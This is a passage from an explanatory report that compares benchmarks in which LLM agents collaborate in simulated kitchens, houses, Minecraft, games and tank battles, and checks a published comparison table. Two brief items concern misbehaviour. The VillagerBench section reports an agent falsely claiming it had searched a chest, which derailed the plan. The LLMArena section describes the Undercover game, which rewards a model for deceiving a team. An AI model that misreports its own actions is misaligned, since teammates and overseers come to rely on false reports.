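# Virtual-environment benchmarks for collaboration among LLM agents: task complexity, forced collaboration and evaluation

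## What are these benchmarks, and how have they been compared?

Virtual-environment benchmarks for collaboration are sets of tasks in simulated worlds that researchers use to measure how well programs run by large language models (LLMs) work together. An LLM is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Since 2023, research groups have put LLMs in control of cooks, robot arms, household helpers, Minecraft characters and tanks, usually several at a time, and recorded how much of a shared job the team completed. Comparisons of these benchmarks often start from a table in *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper that also introduced its own benchmark.

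### Agents, teams and simulated worlds

On its own, a language model keeps no memory between exchanges and cannot observe or change the world, which is why *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as stateless response generators. An LLM agent is a program that runs the model in a loop. The program describes the current situation in words, the model chooses an action, and the program carries it out, then describes the new situation. Qi and colleagues divide each turn of the loop into smaller steps: the agent retrieves relevant memories, reasons about what it has just observed, makes a plan, picks an action from the plan, executes it and writes the result to memory. In a kitchen game, the agent might observe that a pot holds two onions, recall that its partner has gone for a plate, and pick up a third onion.

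Under the definition in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an AI agent must interact with an environment through observation and action, often in pursuit of a goal, so not every product that uses a language model is an agent.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as a triple ⟨G, A, E⟩, where G is the overall goal, A the set of LLM agents and E the environment they share. Each agent has its own view of the environment and its own memory, and it uses separate channels to act on the environment and to send messages to teammates. The environment changes in response to all the agents' combined actions, and its final state usually determines whether the team reached the goal.

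Some researchers use "environment" and "collaboration" more loosely. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), the environment may be just a database or a message channel, and a majority vote among agents counts as a simple form of collaboration. This report uses a stricter definition of collaboration, in which two or more agents act toward a shared goal and their actions depend on one another. Several benchmarks don't fit this definition.

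The usual argument for teams is that one agent has trouble holding every skill a long task needs. Qi and colleagues point to conflicts among its instructions, its objectives and the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and they see specialised roles as the remedy. But a false statement or misdirected message from one agent can spread to the others and make the original mistake hard to find.

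A team's score also depends heavily on how the team is organised. In one of Chu and colleagues' tests, five agents with private calendars had to agree on a 20-minute meeting. When agents running on the model GPT-5-nano negotiated freely, they found a workable time in 1% of cases. With a structured memory and a fixed procedure for proposing and voting on times, they succeeded in 42%. The same change raised the success rate of agents running on Qwen-Plus from 13.5% to 63.5%. A team's score therefore reflects both the model and the program around it, and a benchmark that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

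A virtual environment is a simulated world with rules, which takes in the agents' actions, changes state and reports back. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards). It has seven parts:

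- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, which attaches a number to an action in a state;
- a set of possible observations Ω;
- an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

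The agent never has direct access to the state and must choose its next action from the history of its observations, actions and rewards. If one agent on a team can see the fridge and another the stove, they have something to tell each other, whereas agents that can all see the whole kitchen may not need to communicate. Chu and colleagues criticise many existing benchmarks for giving agents a nearly complete view.

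Li and colleagues favor simulated worlds because practice in the real world is expensive, sometimes dangerous, and impossible to repeat exactly, and it can expose private data. Their example is a self-driving system that learns on public roads, slowly and at the risk of accidents. Repetition is especially useful for studying teamwork, because a researcher can run the same task with one agent, then with two, then with a different model, and attribute any difference to the change. However, people have to build the worlds by hand, which takes effort and covers only a limited range of situations. Li and colleagues also judge existing environments poorly suited to multi-agent settings.

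A benchmark consists of an environment, a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, anyone can compare a new model's results with earlier ones.

### Overcooked-AI

The kitchens in several of these benchmarks are based on *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players control chefs who prepare and serve dishes together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research, Overcooked-AI, because existing environments were not designed to make coordination hard. Their work predates LLM agents, and they wanted to know whether programs that learn to cooperate by playing with other programs can also cooperate with people.

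The only objects in Overcooked-AI are onions, dishes and soups. Players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it, and every player receives a reward of 20. At each timestep a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever it is facing. In the formal model, the transition function takes the actions of all players at once, and one reward function covers the whole team, so no player can gain at another's expense.

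Carroll and colleagues used five kitchen layouts, each with its own difficulty:

- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space in which the players easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives one player the better position for filling pots and the other the better position for delivering soup, so a good team divides the work accordingly.
- *Coordination Ring* obliges the players to coordinate their movements as they travel between opposite corners.
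- *Forced Coordination* separates the players, and neither can serve a dish alone.
- *Counter Circuit* rewards a less obvious plan, in which players pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

The fourth layout has had the most lasting influence. A counter divides the kitchen, with onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving point on the other. The players cannot get in each other's way, so the only difficulty is the joint plan. One player must put the right things on the counter at the right time, and the other must pick them up and use them. Later papers use the term "forced collaboration" for any task designed so that no agent can finish it alone.

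The main finding was that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a model of human play, which Carroll and colleagues had fitted to recordings of people playing together. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. A small example in the paper shows why. An agent chooses a branch of a game worth 8 if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner slips and both receive 1. An opponent's mistake helps the agent in a competitive game, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts everyone, especially when the agent has not allowed for it. A score from one of these kitchens therefore applies to a particular pairing, and a high score with a copy of the same agent may not carry over to another partner.

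Researchers have since adapted the game in different ways. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for models that read images, keeps the three-onion soup but shortens the cooking to 5 timesteps and the whole game to 50. CuisineWorld, the kitchen in *MindAgent* (2023), follows the commercial game more than the research version. It has 33 dishes and 27 ingredients, but leaves out low-level movement and lets every agent reach every location at any time. *ParaCook*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, uses cooking to test whether agents can save time by working in parallel. Sun and colleagues went back to Forced Coordination in Collab-Overcooked, where each of the two cooks has equipment that the other lacks and they share only a counter.

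### Outcome scores and process scores

An outcome score depends only on the result. Success rate and number of completed tasks are common examples, and Sun and colleagues call their use end-to-end evaluation. In Overcooked-AI, two soups earn 40 points. In a kitchen where one player can reach everything, the pair gets that score whether they split the work evenly or one player did all of it. A process score depends on what the agents did along the way, such as whether one asked for an onion when it needed one and whether the other replied sensibly and then fetched it. Sun and colleagues call this process-oriented evaluation.

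Carroll and colleagues used an outcome score, the team's total reward over 400 timesteps, as a proxy for coordination ability, because they held that high rewards in their environment require good coordination. That reasoning is sound for the Forced Coordination kitchen, where both players are needed to deliver any soup, but weaker for kitchens where one fast cook can make up for an idle one.

Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *COOP²* that a team may succeed through individual effort without real cooperation, or fail although its members cooperated fairly well. Two cooks might hand over every ingredient correctly but run out of time on the last plate. An outcome score cannot distinguish that team from one whose members ignored each other, so it gives little help in fixing the fault.

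One difficulty with process scores is that somebody has to decide which requests and actions were right. Sun and colleagues did this by writing out correct sequences of actions in advance. Another method is to have a second language model act as judge, but Chu and colleagues object that such judges have systematic biases, for instance toward longer answers, and that their verdicts vary with the version of the judging model.

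### The comparison table

Sun and colleagues released the Collab-Overcooked paper in February 2025 and published it that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Its table covers eight benchmarks: RoCoBench (robot arms at a shared workbench, which they spell "RocoBench"), TDW-MAT (household agents that move objects), CuisineWorld, LLMArena (a collection of games), CivRealm (a strategy game like *Civilization*), VillagerBench (Minecraft), BattleAgentBench (a tank battle) and Collab-Overcooked. The table's columns are below, with the features of Collab-Overcooked relevant to each.

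| Column | What it concerns | Collab-Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Levels and tasks | How many grades of difficulty there are, and how many tasks | 6 levels, 30 tasks |
| Scalability | Whether the benchmark can grow | Two cooks; researchers can alter the kitchen layout |
| Definition of collaboration | What the benchmark treats as collaboration | One agent initiates a joint step and the other responds |
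| Forced collaboration | Whether the task design stops one agent from finishing alone | Yes, through separate equipment |
| Evaluation | Outcome scores, process scores or both | Both |

E2E stands for end-to-end evaluation, an outcome score, and PO for process-oriented evaluation. NA means "not applicable", and "Partial" is a middle grade between having a property and lacking it. Researchers use "scalability" to mean either that a benchmark allows larger teams or that new tasks and worlds are easy to add. A benchmark can have one of these properties without the other. Below, "extensibility" refers to the second.

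The columns reflect three complaints about earlier benchmarks. One is that a single agent could do many of the tasks alone, so a team's success does not prove teamwork. Another is that researchers have used outcome scores as a proxy for collaboration. Sun and colleagues also object to the lack of fine-grained analysis. A researcher can see that a team failed, but not whether an agent failed to ask for help, asked for the wrong thing or received no useful answer.

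The first two complaints are closely connected. When a task forces collaboration, success shows that some collaboration took place, so the outcome score is a better proxy for collaboration. Failure is still ambiguous, because a team can also fail when one member misreads the recipe. This ambiguity affects forced tasks as much as any others, and it is the best argument for the third complaint.

Sun and colleagues drew up the table while presenting their own benchmark as a rival to the other seven, and the columns follow the features they had built into it. Papers that introduce a benchmark normally compare it with earlier work in this way. Chu and colleagues criticise earlier work for giving agents too full a view and for scoring mainly end-to-end performance, and their benchmark restricts the view and tests communication methods separately. Zhang and colleagues find that existing benchmarks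 neglect time efficiency, which ParaCook measures. *CoCoBench* (2026), which introduces 897 household task instances, criticises earlier classifications for often mixing several kinds of dependency between agents in a single task, and it scores four kinds of coordination separately.

The table may still be right, but its entries for the other seven benchmarks need to be checked against their papers. The following sections check the table column by column. Some columns, such as the number of tasks, are easy to check, while others require judgement. Whether a task forces collaboration depends on the exact rules of its environment, and whether a benchmark defines collaboration depends on how much its makers must have written for it to count as a definition.

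## What do the agents do in each benchmark?

Seven of the eight benchmarks in the table are older than Collab-Overcooked, and they have little in common except that a language model chooses the moves. Some seemingly minor rules, such as how far a robot arm can reach or whether sending a message takes time, matter a good deal for judging teamwork.

### RoCoBench: robot arms at a table

*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) presents a method for controlling several robots with LLMs and a benchmark, RoCoBench, to test it. RoCoBench simulates a tabletop with a physics engine (software that computes how solid objects move and collide). Two or three robots stand around the table. Most of the benchmark's robots are industrial arms, and one is a humanoid. Each robot has its own LLM agent with a name such as Alice, Bob or Chad.

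The benchmark has six tasks that differ in three ways. A task is parallel if the robots can do its parts at the same time or in any order, and sequential if the parts must follow one another. Observation is shared if all the robots receive the same information and asymmetric if they don't. Workspace overlap is a rating of how close together the robots work.

| Task | Robots | Job | Parts | Observation | Overlap |
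|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Floor | 2 | Sweep cubes into a dustpan and tip them into a bin | Parallel | Asymmetric | Medium |
| Pack Grocery | 2 | Move groceries from the table into a bin | Parallel | Shared | Medium |
| Move Rope | 2 | Lift a rope over a wall and lay it in a groove | Parallel | Shared | High |
| Arrange Cabinet | 3 | Hold two doors open while the third robot takes out the cups | Sequential | Asymmetric | High |
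| Make Sandwich | 2 | Stack ingredients from both sides of the table in the right order | Sequential | Asymmetric | Low |
| Sort Cubes | 3 | Bring three cubes to their own panels | Sequential | Shared | Low |

Sort Cubes is the easiest to follow on paper. Seven panels lie in a row. Alice can reach panels 1 to 3, Bob panels 3 to 5 and Chad panels 5 to 7. The blue square belongs on panel 2, the pink polygon on panel 4 and the yellow trapezoid on panel 6. Suppose the blue square starts on panel 5, the pink polygon on panel 1 and the yellow trapezoid on panel 3, a position that Mandi and colleagues use in one of their test questions. If the arms keep clear of one another, three rounds are enough:

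1. Alice moves the pink polygon to panel 3, and Bob moves the yellow trapezoid to panel 5.
2. Bob moves the blue square to panel 3, and Chad puts the yellow trapezoid on panel 6.
3. Alice puts the blue square on panel 2, and Bob puts the pink polygon on panel 4.

No plan can be shorter, because Bob has to handle all three cubes and can move only one in a round.

A program gives each agent a written description generated from the exact state of the simulation, instead of camera images. What the description includes depends on the task. In Sort Cubes, it gives every agent the locations of all the cubes. In Make Sandwich, it covers only what the agent's own gripper holds, what food is on its own side and what is on the cutting board. In Arrange Cabinet, it lists the objects the agent can reach but not those the others can reach, so the agents have to ask each other.

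Before each action, the robots hold a round of dialogue. Each agent's prompt contains the overall task, the dialogue and actions from earlier rounds, the robot's abilities and limits, instructions on how to reply, and the current observation. An agent ends its message by either passing the discussion on or proposing a final plan with one action for every robot. It can propose a plan only after every agent has spoken at least once.

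A program then checks the plan in a fixed order:

1. The text has the right format and contains the required keywords.
2. Each action respects the rules of the task and the limits of the robot.
3. Each arm can physically reach its target position.
4. The arms do not collide in those positions.
5. Where the task requires a path, every point along it is reachable, free of collisions and evenly spaced.

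If the plan fails a check, the program adds the reason to every agent's prompt and the agents talk again. After a set number of failed plans, the round ends without movement. A valid plan goes to a motion planner, a conventional algorithm that computes paths for all the arms together, so the LLMs never control the joints directly.

The available actions vary by task. In Sort Cubes, a robot can move a cube to a panel or wait. In Sweep Floor, the robots can move to a cube, sweep it into the dustpan and empty the dustpan. In Pack Grocery and Move Rope, the agents must also write a path as a series of 3D points. An episode ends when the robots complete the task or when they run out of rounds, which counts as a failure.

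Mandi and colleagues added RoCoBench-Text, a set of more than 260 questions that a model answers without any simulation. In one question, Chad's gripper has broken during a sandwich task. The correct reply is to tell Dave to carry on alone, because the recipe needs nothing more from Chad's side.

### TDW-MAT and C-WAH: fetching objects in a house

The robots in RoCoBench can discuss a plan while the simulated world stands still. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) wanted conversation to take time, as it does between people. In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, they extended two existing household simulations so that agents could send messages, and each message used time the agent could have spent on something else.

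ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) is the larger of the two. Two humanoid agents collect objects in a furnished house with living rooms, offices, kitchens and bedrooms, and carry them to a goal position. Ten target objects and two to five containers are placed around the rooms where they would plausibly be found. In the food version, the targets are items such as apples and burgers, and the containers are bowls, plates and tea trays. In the other version, the targets are items such as pens and purses, and the containers are baskets. An agent can hold two things at once, and a container holds up to three objects, so it is often worth looking for a container first.

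Zhang and colleagues reproduce a prompt from the middle of a game in which Alice and Bob have to bring three pens, a lighter, three iPods, two purses and a key to a bed. Alice has already put an iPod, a purse and a pen in a plastic basket and carried it to the bed. The team loses containers on delivery, so it can't use that basket again. Bob has brought the key and the other purse. After 1,313 of the 3,000 frames, Alice is in the bedroom with empty hands. The prompt also lists two iPods in the office, a pen in one living room and another basket in a second living room.

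The program gives the model ten options at this point. Some are to fetch a particular object, others are to go to a particular room, and one is to send a message the model has already drafted, asking Bob to collect the iPods. The model chooses to fetch the pen.

Each agent receives a color image and a depth image from its own viewpoint, along with its position and any messages. The depth image records how far away each point is. A separate vision model identifies the objects, and a program combines them into a map and writes the description that the LLM reads. The description may be out of date, because the other agent can move things in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with "oracle perception", in which the simulator identifies every object perfectly.

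Agents send messages in ordinary language, up to 500 characters per frame. The agents that Zhang and colleagues built write a message first, then decide whether to send it or do something else. Every dialogue starts with two scripted greetings, in which Alice and Bob promise to report what they find and to ask for help when they need it.

Agents have seven basic actions: move forward half a meter, turn left or right by 15 degrees, grasp, put an object into a container, drop, and send a message. The LLM chooses higher-level actions, such as "fetch the pen", and an ordinary program finds the route and carries out the movements. An episode lasts at most 3,000 frames, and the score is based on how many of the objects have arrived.

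In the sister environment, Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH), agents do five kinds of housework: preparing afternoon tea, washing dishes, preparing a meal, putting away groceries and setting a dinner table. Each task has three to five subgoals of the form "put this on or in that". In one example, the agents must put a wine, a pancake, a poundcake, a juice and an apple on the kitchen table. Most of the work is searching. Bob has found an apple and offered to check the bathroom and bedroom, while Alice is going through the kitchen cabinets one at a time and has yet to check the fridges, stove and microwave.

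C-WAH differs from TDW-MAT in several rules. Agents can open and close containers such as cabinets. They receive either images, as in TDW-MAT, or a symbolic description of every object in their current room. Sending a message takes one whole step, messages are again limited to 500 characters, and the team has 250 steps to satisfy all the subgoals. Zhang and colleagues also had eight people play the part of Alice, with a chat box for messages to Bob.

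### CuisineWorld: a kitchen with one dispatcher

In CuisineWorld, one LLM acts as a central planner and issues every cook's actions; the cooks never speak to one another. *MindAgent* calls this planner the "dispatcher" and formalizes the game as a decision problem for a single agent that can see everything.

The kitchen is described in text and has a storage area for ingredients, a serving table and eight kinds of cooking tool, including a pan and a blender. Two to four robots work in it. Dish orders arrive at a fixed interval, and each has a time limit that depends on the dish's complexity. The robots complete an order by bringing the matching dish to the serving table in time; otherwise the order expires and counts as failed. The researchers varied the interval between orders to make the kitchen quiet or overloaded.

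Tuna sashimi is one of the simplest orders because it requires only chopped tuna. The dispatcher sends a robot to storage to take the tuna, then to the chopping tool to put the tuna in and switch the tool on. The robot does not respond to commands while it is chopping. Afterwards it picks up the result, goes to the serving table and puts the dish down. This takes eight commands, and a robot receives only one per step, so another robot can start on the next order in the meantime. A dish such as pork pasta goes through several tools, so more than one robot can work on it. A screen from the version for human players shows a 60-step game at its second step, with an order for tuna sushi that will expire in 24 steps.

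At every step the dispatcher reads a full description of the kitchen, including the contents of each location, which tools are in use, where each robot is and what it is holding. The prompt also contains the recipes, the rules, some hints and a demonstration of a different dish. If the dispatcher breaks a rule, for instance by giving one robot two commands, the game returns an error message that the dispatcher can use in the next step.

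The five commands are to go to a location, get an item, put down everything the robot holds, activate a tool, and do nothing. The dispatcher must write one command for each robot. The game executes them in the order written, which matters when two robots need the same tool. An episode ends after a fixed number of steps, even if orders remain open.

*MindAgent* also describes games in which a person cooks alongside one, two or three robots controlled by the dispatcher. A smaller adaptation is set in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks. Two characters, Alex and Steve, hunt animals, cook the meat in a furnace and store it in a chest, and a human player can give them spoken instructions.

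### VillagerBench: building, cooking and escaping in Minecraft

*VillagerAgent* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced VillagerBench, a Minecraft benchmark with three kinds of task. The main tests used 100 construction tasks, 100 cooking tasks and 25 escape rooms. Each kind emphasizes a different dependency between the parts of a job. Construction emphasizes where things must go, cooking emphasizes what must exist before something else can, and the escape rooms emphasize when actions must happen.

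In a construction task, the agents receive a written blueprint that lists each block's position and, where it matters, the direction it faces. One blueprint describes a small flower bed with grass blocks in the middle, wooden trapdoors around the edge, and a daisy, a poppy and a dandelion on top. The agents fetch the materials from a chest, walk to the site and place the blocks. They can divide up the trapdoors as they like, but they have to place the grass before the flowers that go on it. The full design also lets the agents mine their materials in a "factory", but Dong and colleagues left this step out of their tests because the tasks were already complex enough.

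In the cooking tasks, the agents make either a cake or rabbit stew. The stew requires a baked potato, a cooked rabbit, a bowl, a carrot and a brown mushroom. One agent might take a potato from a chest and bake it in a furnace while the other hunts a rabbit. They must then cook the rabbit in a furnace and bring all five ingredients together to craft the stew. The ingredients may be in containers or out in the world, so the same recipe can require a different plan each time.

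The escape rooms measure ten blocks by ten and stand in a line. Each has a puzzle and a sign with a hint. In a basic puzzle, two agents must press switches in different places at the same time to open a door. In another, the team must stand on all the pressure plates at once to clear a stone wall. The default waiting time for such a joint action is 30 seconds. Agents can also be in separate rooms, where they cannot help each other directly. Dong and colleagues wrote 18 elementary puzzles and a generator that combines them into complete challenges and checks that a solution exists.

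Teams are usually pairs, again named Alice and Bob, but some tests used three agents, and one series of construction tests compared teams of one, two, four and eight.

An agent learns about its surroundings through commands that scan for nearby objects and creatures, look up what a chest contains or read a sign. It receives the results as text. Dong and colleagues' own control program, VillagerAgent, combines the local views of all the agents into a single record of the world. An LLM uses this record to divide the job into subtasks, and another step assigns them to agents.

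How the agents talk depends on the program that runs them. The instructions for VillagerAgent's task-dividing model state that the agents cannot communicate with each other, so it should keep their subtasks independent, but the briefing for the escape rooms describes communication as essential. Dong and colleagues also ran the cooking tasks with AgentVerse, an earlier multi-agent program with a discussion stage. In one discussion, an agent named Alice said it had searched a chest when it had not, and the later steps of the plan relied on this mistake.

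The large action library includes walking, mining, placing blocks, crafting, smelting, fighting, operating levers and doors, and handing an item to a teammate. Each type of task offers about ten actions. Construction tasks include commands to build and remove a dirt ladder for reaching high places, while cooking tasks add using a furnace and hunting. In VillagerAgent, an agent has at most six cycles of action and observation, or 120 seconds, to work on a subtask before control returns to the planner. The run ends when the agents complete the task or exceed the expected time.

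### LLMArena: seven short games

*LLMARENA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses seven board, card and word games, most of them for two players, whereas agents in the benchmarks described so far move about and handle objects. It is built on PettingZoo, a software library with a standard interface for multi-agent games. The agents' prompts contain the rules, the game's current state and history, and a list of possible actions.

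Two of the games are played competitively on a board. In TicTacToe, the players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a row wins. In ConnectFour, they take turns dropping pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns. Each piece falls to the lowest free space in the chosen column, and the first to get four in a row wins. Both games end in a draw if the board fills up with no winner. The players see the whole board but cannot talk to each other.

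Two more games have hidden information. In Texas Hold'em, a form of poker, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages, with four rounds of betting in total. A player can fold, check or call, raise by half the pot, raise by the full pot or bet everything. Bid is an auction in which each player receives a private valuation of an item and names a price without seeing the other's bid. The higher bidder wins the item and earns its valuation minus its bid, so a player who bids the full valuation gains nothing by winning.

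In Bargain, which Chen and colleagues describe as semi-cooperative, two players must agree on how to divide a pool of items. Each player has its own secret values for the items. Once they agree, the player whose share is worth more by its own values wins.

Undercover is a conversation game for five players. Four receive one word, such as "tea", and the fifth, the undercover player, receives a similar one, such as "coffee". Each player describes their word without knowing for certain who holds the other one, and then they all vote on who the undercover player is. "People drink it in the morning" is a safe clue for either word, but "it comes from leaves" would help the four identify one another and expose the fifth. The four win if the vote finds the undercover player, who wins by surviving two rounds. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the four are always copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI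 model, and the model under test plays the fifth.

In Hanabi, the cooperative game in the set, two copies of the same model build "fireworks" by playing cards in the right order. Each player can see the other's cards but not its own. If the next firework needs a red 1 and the first player sees one in its partner's hand, it can spend an information token to reveal something about that card, and the partner can then play it. Players communicate only through moves in the game. When tokens run short, a player can discard a card to gain another token, but risks losing a card the team needs. Under the usual rules, a game ends when the team completes every firework, makes too many mistakes or runs out of cards, and both players receive the same points.

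### BattleAgentBench: tanks in seven stages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, also mixed cooperation with competition, but they used one game and changed the teams from stage to stage. The game is based on Battle City, in which players drive tanks around a map, shoot through walls and attack bases. The map is 512 units square. Tanks and bases are 32 units wide, and pieces of wall are 8. A tank can move in four directions and shoots the way it is facing. Walls and other tanks block its path, so it must go around them or shoot them. An agent's tank withstands five hits, while the tanks of non-player characters (NPCs), which move and fire at random, withstand one.

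The seven stages run as follows:

1. One agent drives to a base as quickly as possible.
2. The agent has the same goal, but NPC tanks are in the way.
3. Two agents on the same side protect their own base and try to destroy an enemy base.
4. Two agents on opposite sides each attack the other's base.
5. Four agents form two teams of two, and each team has a base.
6. Four agents play for four different teams but may form temporary alliances.
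7. Several teams of two compete, and agents may cooperate both with their teammate and, temporarily, with other teams.

Wang and colleagues give two sizes for the last stage. Their description has eight agents in four teams (Red, Blue, Green and Yellow), but the table of settings in their appendix has six agents in three teams. The paper does not explain the difference. The table may be the better guide to what they ran, because it lists the settings for the evaluation.

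At each turn, the game server sends an agent the state of the game. A template turns this into text that also includes the goal, the instructions, the possible moves and the required answer format. The agent replies with an action. In stages that allow cooperation, it can also send a specific proposal in ordinary language, which the other agent can accept or reject.

In a typical turn in stage 3, one agent might propose to attack the enemy base while its partner stays near their own. If the partner agrees, the first agent turns toward the enemy base, shoots a hole in the wall and drives through, while the second deals with NPC tanks that come too close. Wang and colleagues reproduce a real turn from stage 7, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, controlled a tank. The model identified the most dangerous enemy, moved toward it, and asked its teammate to help destroy that tank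 first.

In the larger stages, the model under test controls only the first agent or the first team, and a small open model, Yi-1.5-9B, controls the other tanks. Stage 3 has only one team, and the model under test controls both agents. An episode lasts at most 60 turns in the first two stages and 80 in the others. Wang and colleagues set these limits partly to control the cost of calling the models.

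### CivRealm: rival civilizations

CivRealm has the broadest rules of the seven benchmarks. Siyuan Qi, Shuo Chen and colleagues published it in 2024 and built it on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Each player leads a people from its first settlement and develops its cities, science and armies. The full game is long, so CivRealm also has mini-games, short scenarios about one aspect of play, such as a battle, the growth of a city or a trade in technologies.

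A player begins with a few units on a mostly unknown map. Settlers build a city, workers improve the land around it, and an explorer uncovers the surrounding country and eventually meets a neighbor. The two players might then trade technologies that the other lacks and make peace while both are still weak. A few dozen turns later, one of them may decide to go to war for the other's cities.

Each civilization is a player, and the number of players can change during the game because one civilization can conquer another and a civil war can create a new one. A player knows only the parts of the map that its units have explored, and sees current events only near its own units and cities. Players conduct diplomacy through treaties, in which they can offer things like technologies, gold, maps, a ceasefire or an alliance. Their other actions are giving orders to units and cities and making decisions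 about research, taxes and government.

Several LLMs may also control one civilization. In one of the two language-based players that came with CivRealm, each unit has its own LLM worker, which sees only a small area of the map around it. The other player adds an adviser, an LLM that looks at the state of the whole nation and guides the workers. Teamwork is therefore possible both between rival players who sign a treaty and among the workers of a single player.

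A full game ends when one player conquers the others or is the first to send a spaceship to another star. If nobody does either before the turn limit, the player with the highest score wins.

### The rules side by side

The table lists C-WAH separately from TDW-MAT because their rules differ.

| Benchmark | World | Agents | What an agent sees | Communication | Main actions | End of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
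| RoCoBench | Simulated tabletop | 2 or 3 | Text about all or part of the scene | Dialogue before each action | Pick, place, wait; others by task | Task complete or rounds used up |
| TDW-MAT | House in 3D | 2 | Images from its own viewpoint | Messages that take time | Move, turn, grasp, put in, drop | 3,000 frames at most |
| C-WAH | Household | 2 | Objects in the same room, or images | Messages that take one step | Walk, turn, grasp, open, close, put | Subgoals met or 250 steps |
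| CuisineWorld | Kitchen in text | 2 to 4 robots, one planner | The planner sees everything | None between robots | Go, get, put, activate, do nothing | Fixed number of steps |
| VillagerBench | Minecraft | Usually 2 or 3; 1 to 8 in one test | Surroundings, chests and signs, as text | Depends on the control program | Walk, mine, place, craft, cook, hand over | Task complete or time exceeded |
| LLMArena | Seven board, card and word games | 2; 5 in Undercover | Game state as text, with some information hidden | Talk in Undercover and Bargain; hints in Hanabi | Moves of each game | Rules of each game |
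| BattleAgentBench | Tank battle | 1, 2 or 4; 6 or 8 in stage 7 | Game state as text | Optional messages where cooperation is possible | Move, shoot | 60 or 80 turns at most |
| CivRealm | Civilization-type strategy game | Varies during the game | Explored map and current events nearby | Treaties | Orders to units and cities, research, diplomacy | Conquest, spaceship or turn limit |

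## What does each benchmark count as collaboration?

Few of the eight benchmarks formally define collaboration. For the rest, a reader has to infer a definition from the rules, who makes the decisions and what earns points. Some benchmarks do not meet the strict definition of collaboration, because one model decides for all the agents or because the agents do not share a goal.

### One planner or several agents

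Zhang and colleagues model the tasks in TDW-MAT and C-WAH as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process with messages added. In this model, several agents each observe only part of the environment and choose their own actions. Each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ, which includes sending a message as well as moving and handling objects. It also has its own set of observations Oᵢ, which combine what its sensors pick up with the messages it receives. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents, and the team shares a single reward function that takes the cost of actions into account.

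*MindAgent* uses a simpler model for CuisineWorld, with only one set of actions. Each action is a list containing one command for each robot. With three robots and ten possible commands for each, the dispatcher would have to choose among 1,000 lists at every step, and a fourth robot would raise that to 10,000. This is a hard scheduling problem, in which the dispatcher alone assigns jobs to the robots over time. The robots have no information that the dispatcher lacks, and they cannot misunderstand or refuse a command.

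The paper justifies this design on practical grounds, since one central model needs fewer calls and less text than a separate model for each robot. It uses "collaboration" to mean the robots' joint output under pressure, and its collaboration score measures how well the dispatcher performs as orders arrive faster. CuisineWorld has more than one decision maker only when a person cooks beside the robots, because the dispatcher does not control that person and has to plan around them.

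Dong and colleagues treat collaboration as handling the dependencies between parts of a job. Their benchmark, VillagerBench, can have one planner or several, and their program, VillagerAgent, handles the dependencies centrally. Its LLM divides a job into subtasks and records which ones must come first. The result is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows show the order of the subtasks and never form a loop. For rabbit stew, arrows might lead from "bake the potato" and "cook the rabbit" to "craft the stew". Free agents can work in parallel on any subtasks whose prerequisites are finished.

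The planner has to keep the agents' subtasks independent, so it handles most of the dependencies that the benchmark is meant to test. Each agent reads a summary of its teammates' situation and decides only how to do its own part, whereas the AgentVerse agents discuss the plan first. A good VillagerBench score can therefore come from agents that agreed on a plan or from agents that followed the planner's.

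Dong and colleagues also measure how evenly the agents share the working time, and count a more even split as better. This is a different idea of collaboration, closer to fairness. Two agents that each build half a wall would do well by this measure without depending on each other, while a pair in which one agent briefly opens a door for the other would do badly.

In RoCoBench, too, the number of decision makers depends on the program that controls the robots. Mandi and colleagues argue that robots with different information and abilities cannot coordinate meaningfully without talking first. They compared their dialogue method with a central planner, a single LLM that sees the whole scene, knows what every robot can do and plans all the actions at once. The dialogue method is also partly centralized, because one robot writes the final plan, but that plan may depend on something only another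 robot knew.

Of the benchmarks discussed so far, TDW-MAT separates its agents most clearly. Alice and Bob each choose their own actions throughout, from their own partial view of the house. Zhang and colleagues measure cooperation as the gain in efficiency over an agent working alone, so two agents could improve the score by searching different rooms. When the researchers switched off messages between two AI agents, performance did not drop significantly. They attribute this to the difficulty of communicating efficiently when every message takes time.

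### Teammates, allies and opponents

Several decision makers may also have conflicting goals. Chen and colleagues list "team collaboration" as one of the seven abilities that LLMArena is meant to assess, and they link it to two of the seven games, Hanabi and Undercover.

Hanabi fits the strict definition well because the players share a reward and need each other's hints. But both players are copies of the same model, so a high score, like those of the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained, may not carry over to another partner.

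In Undercover, the model under test always plays the undercover player, against a team of other players. Its score is the share of 100 games in which it escapes detection. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the other players because GPT-4 would have made it nearly impossible for other models to win. A high score shows that a model is good at guessing what the others know and giving vague clues, which helps it deceive a team.

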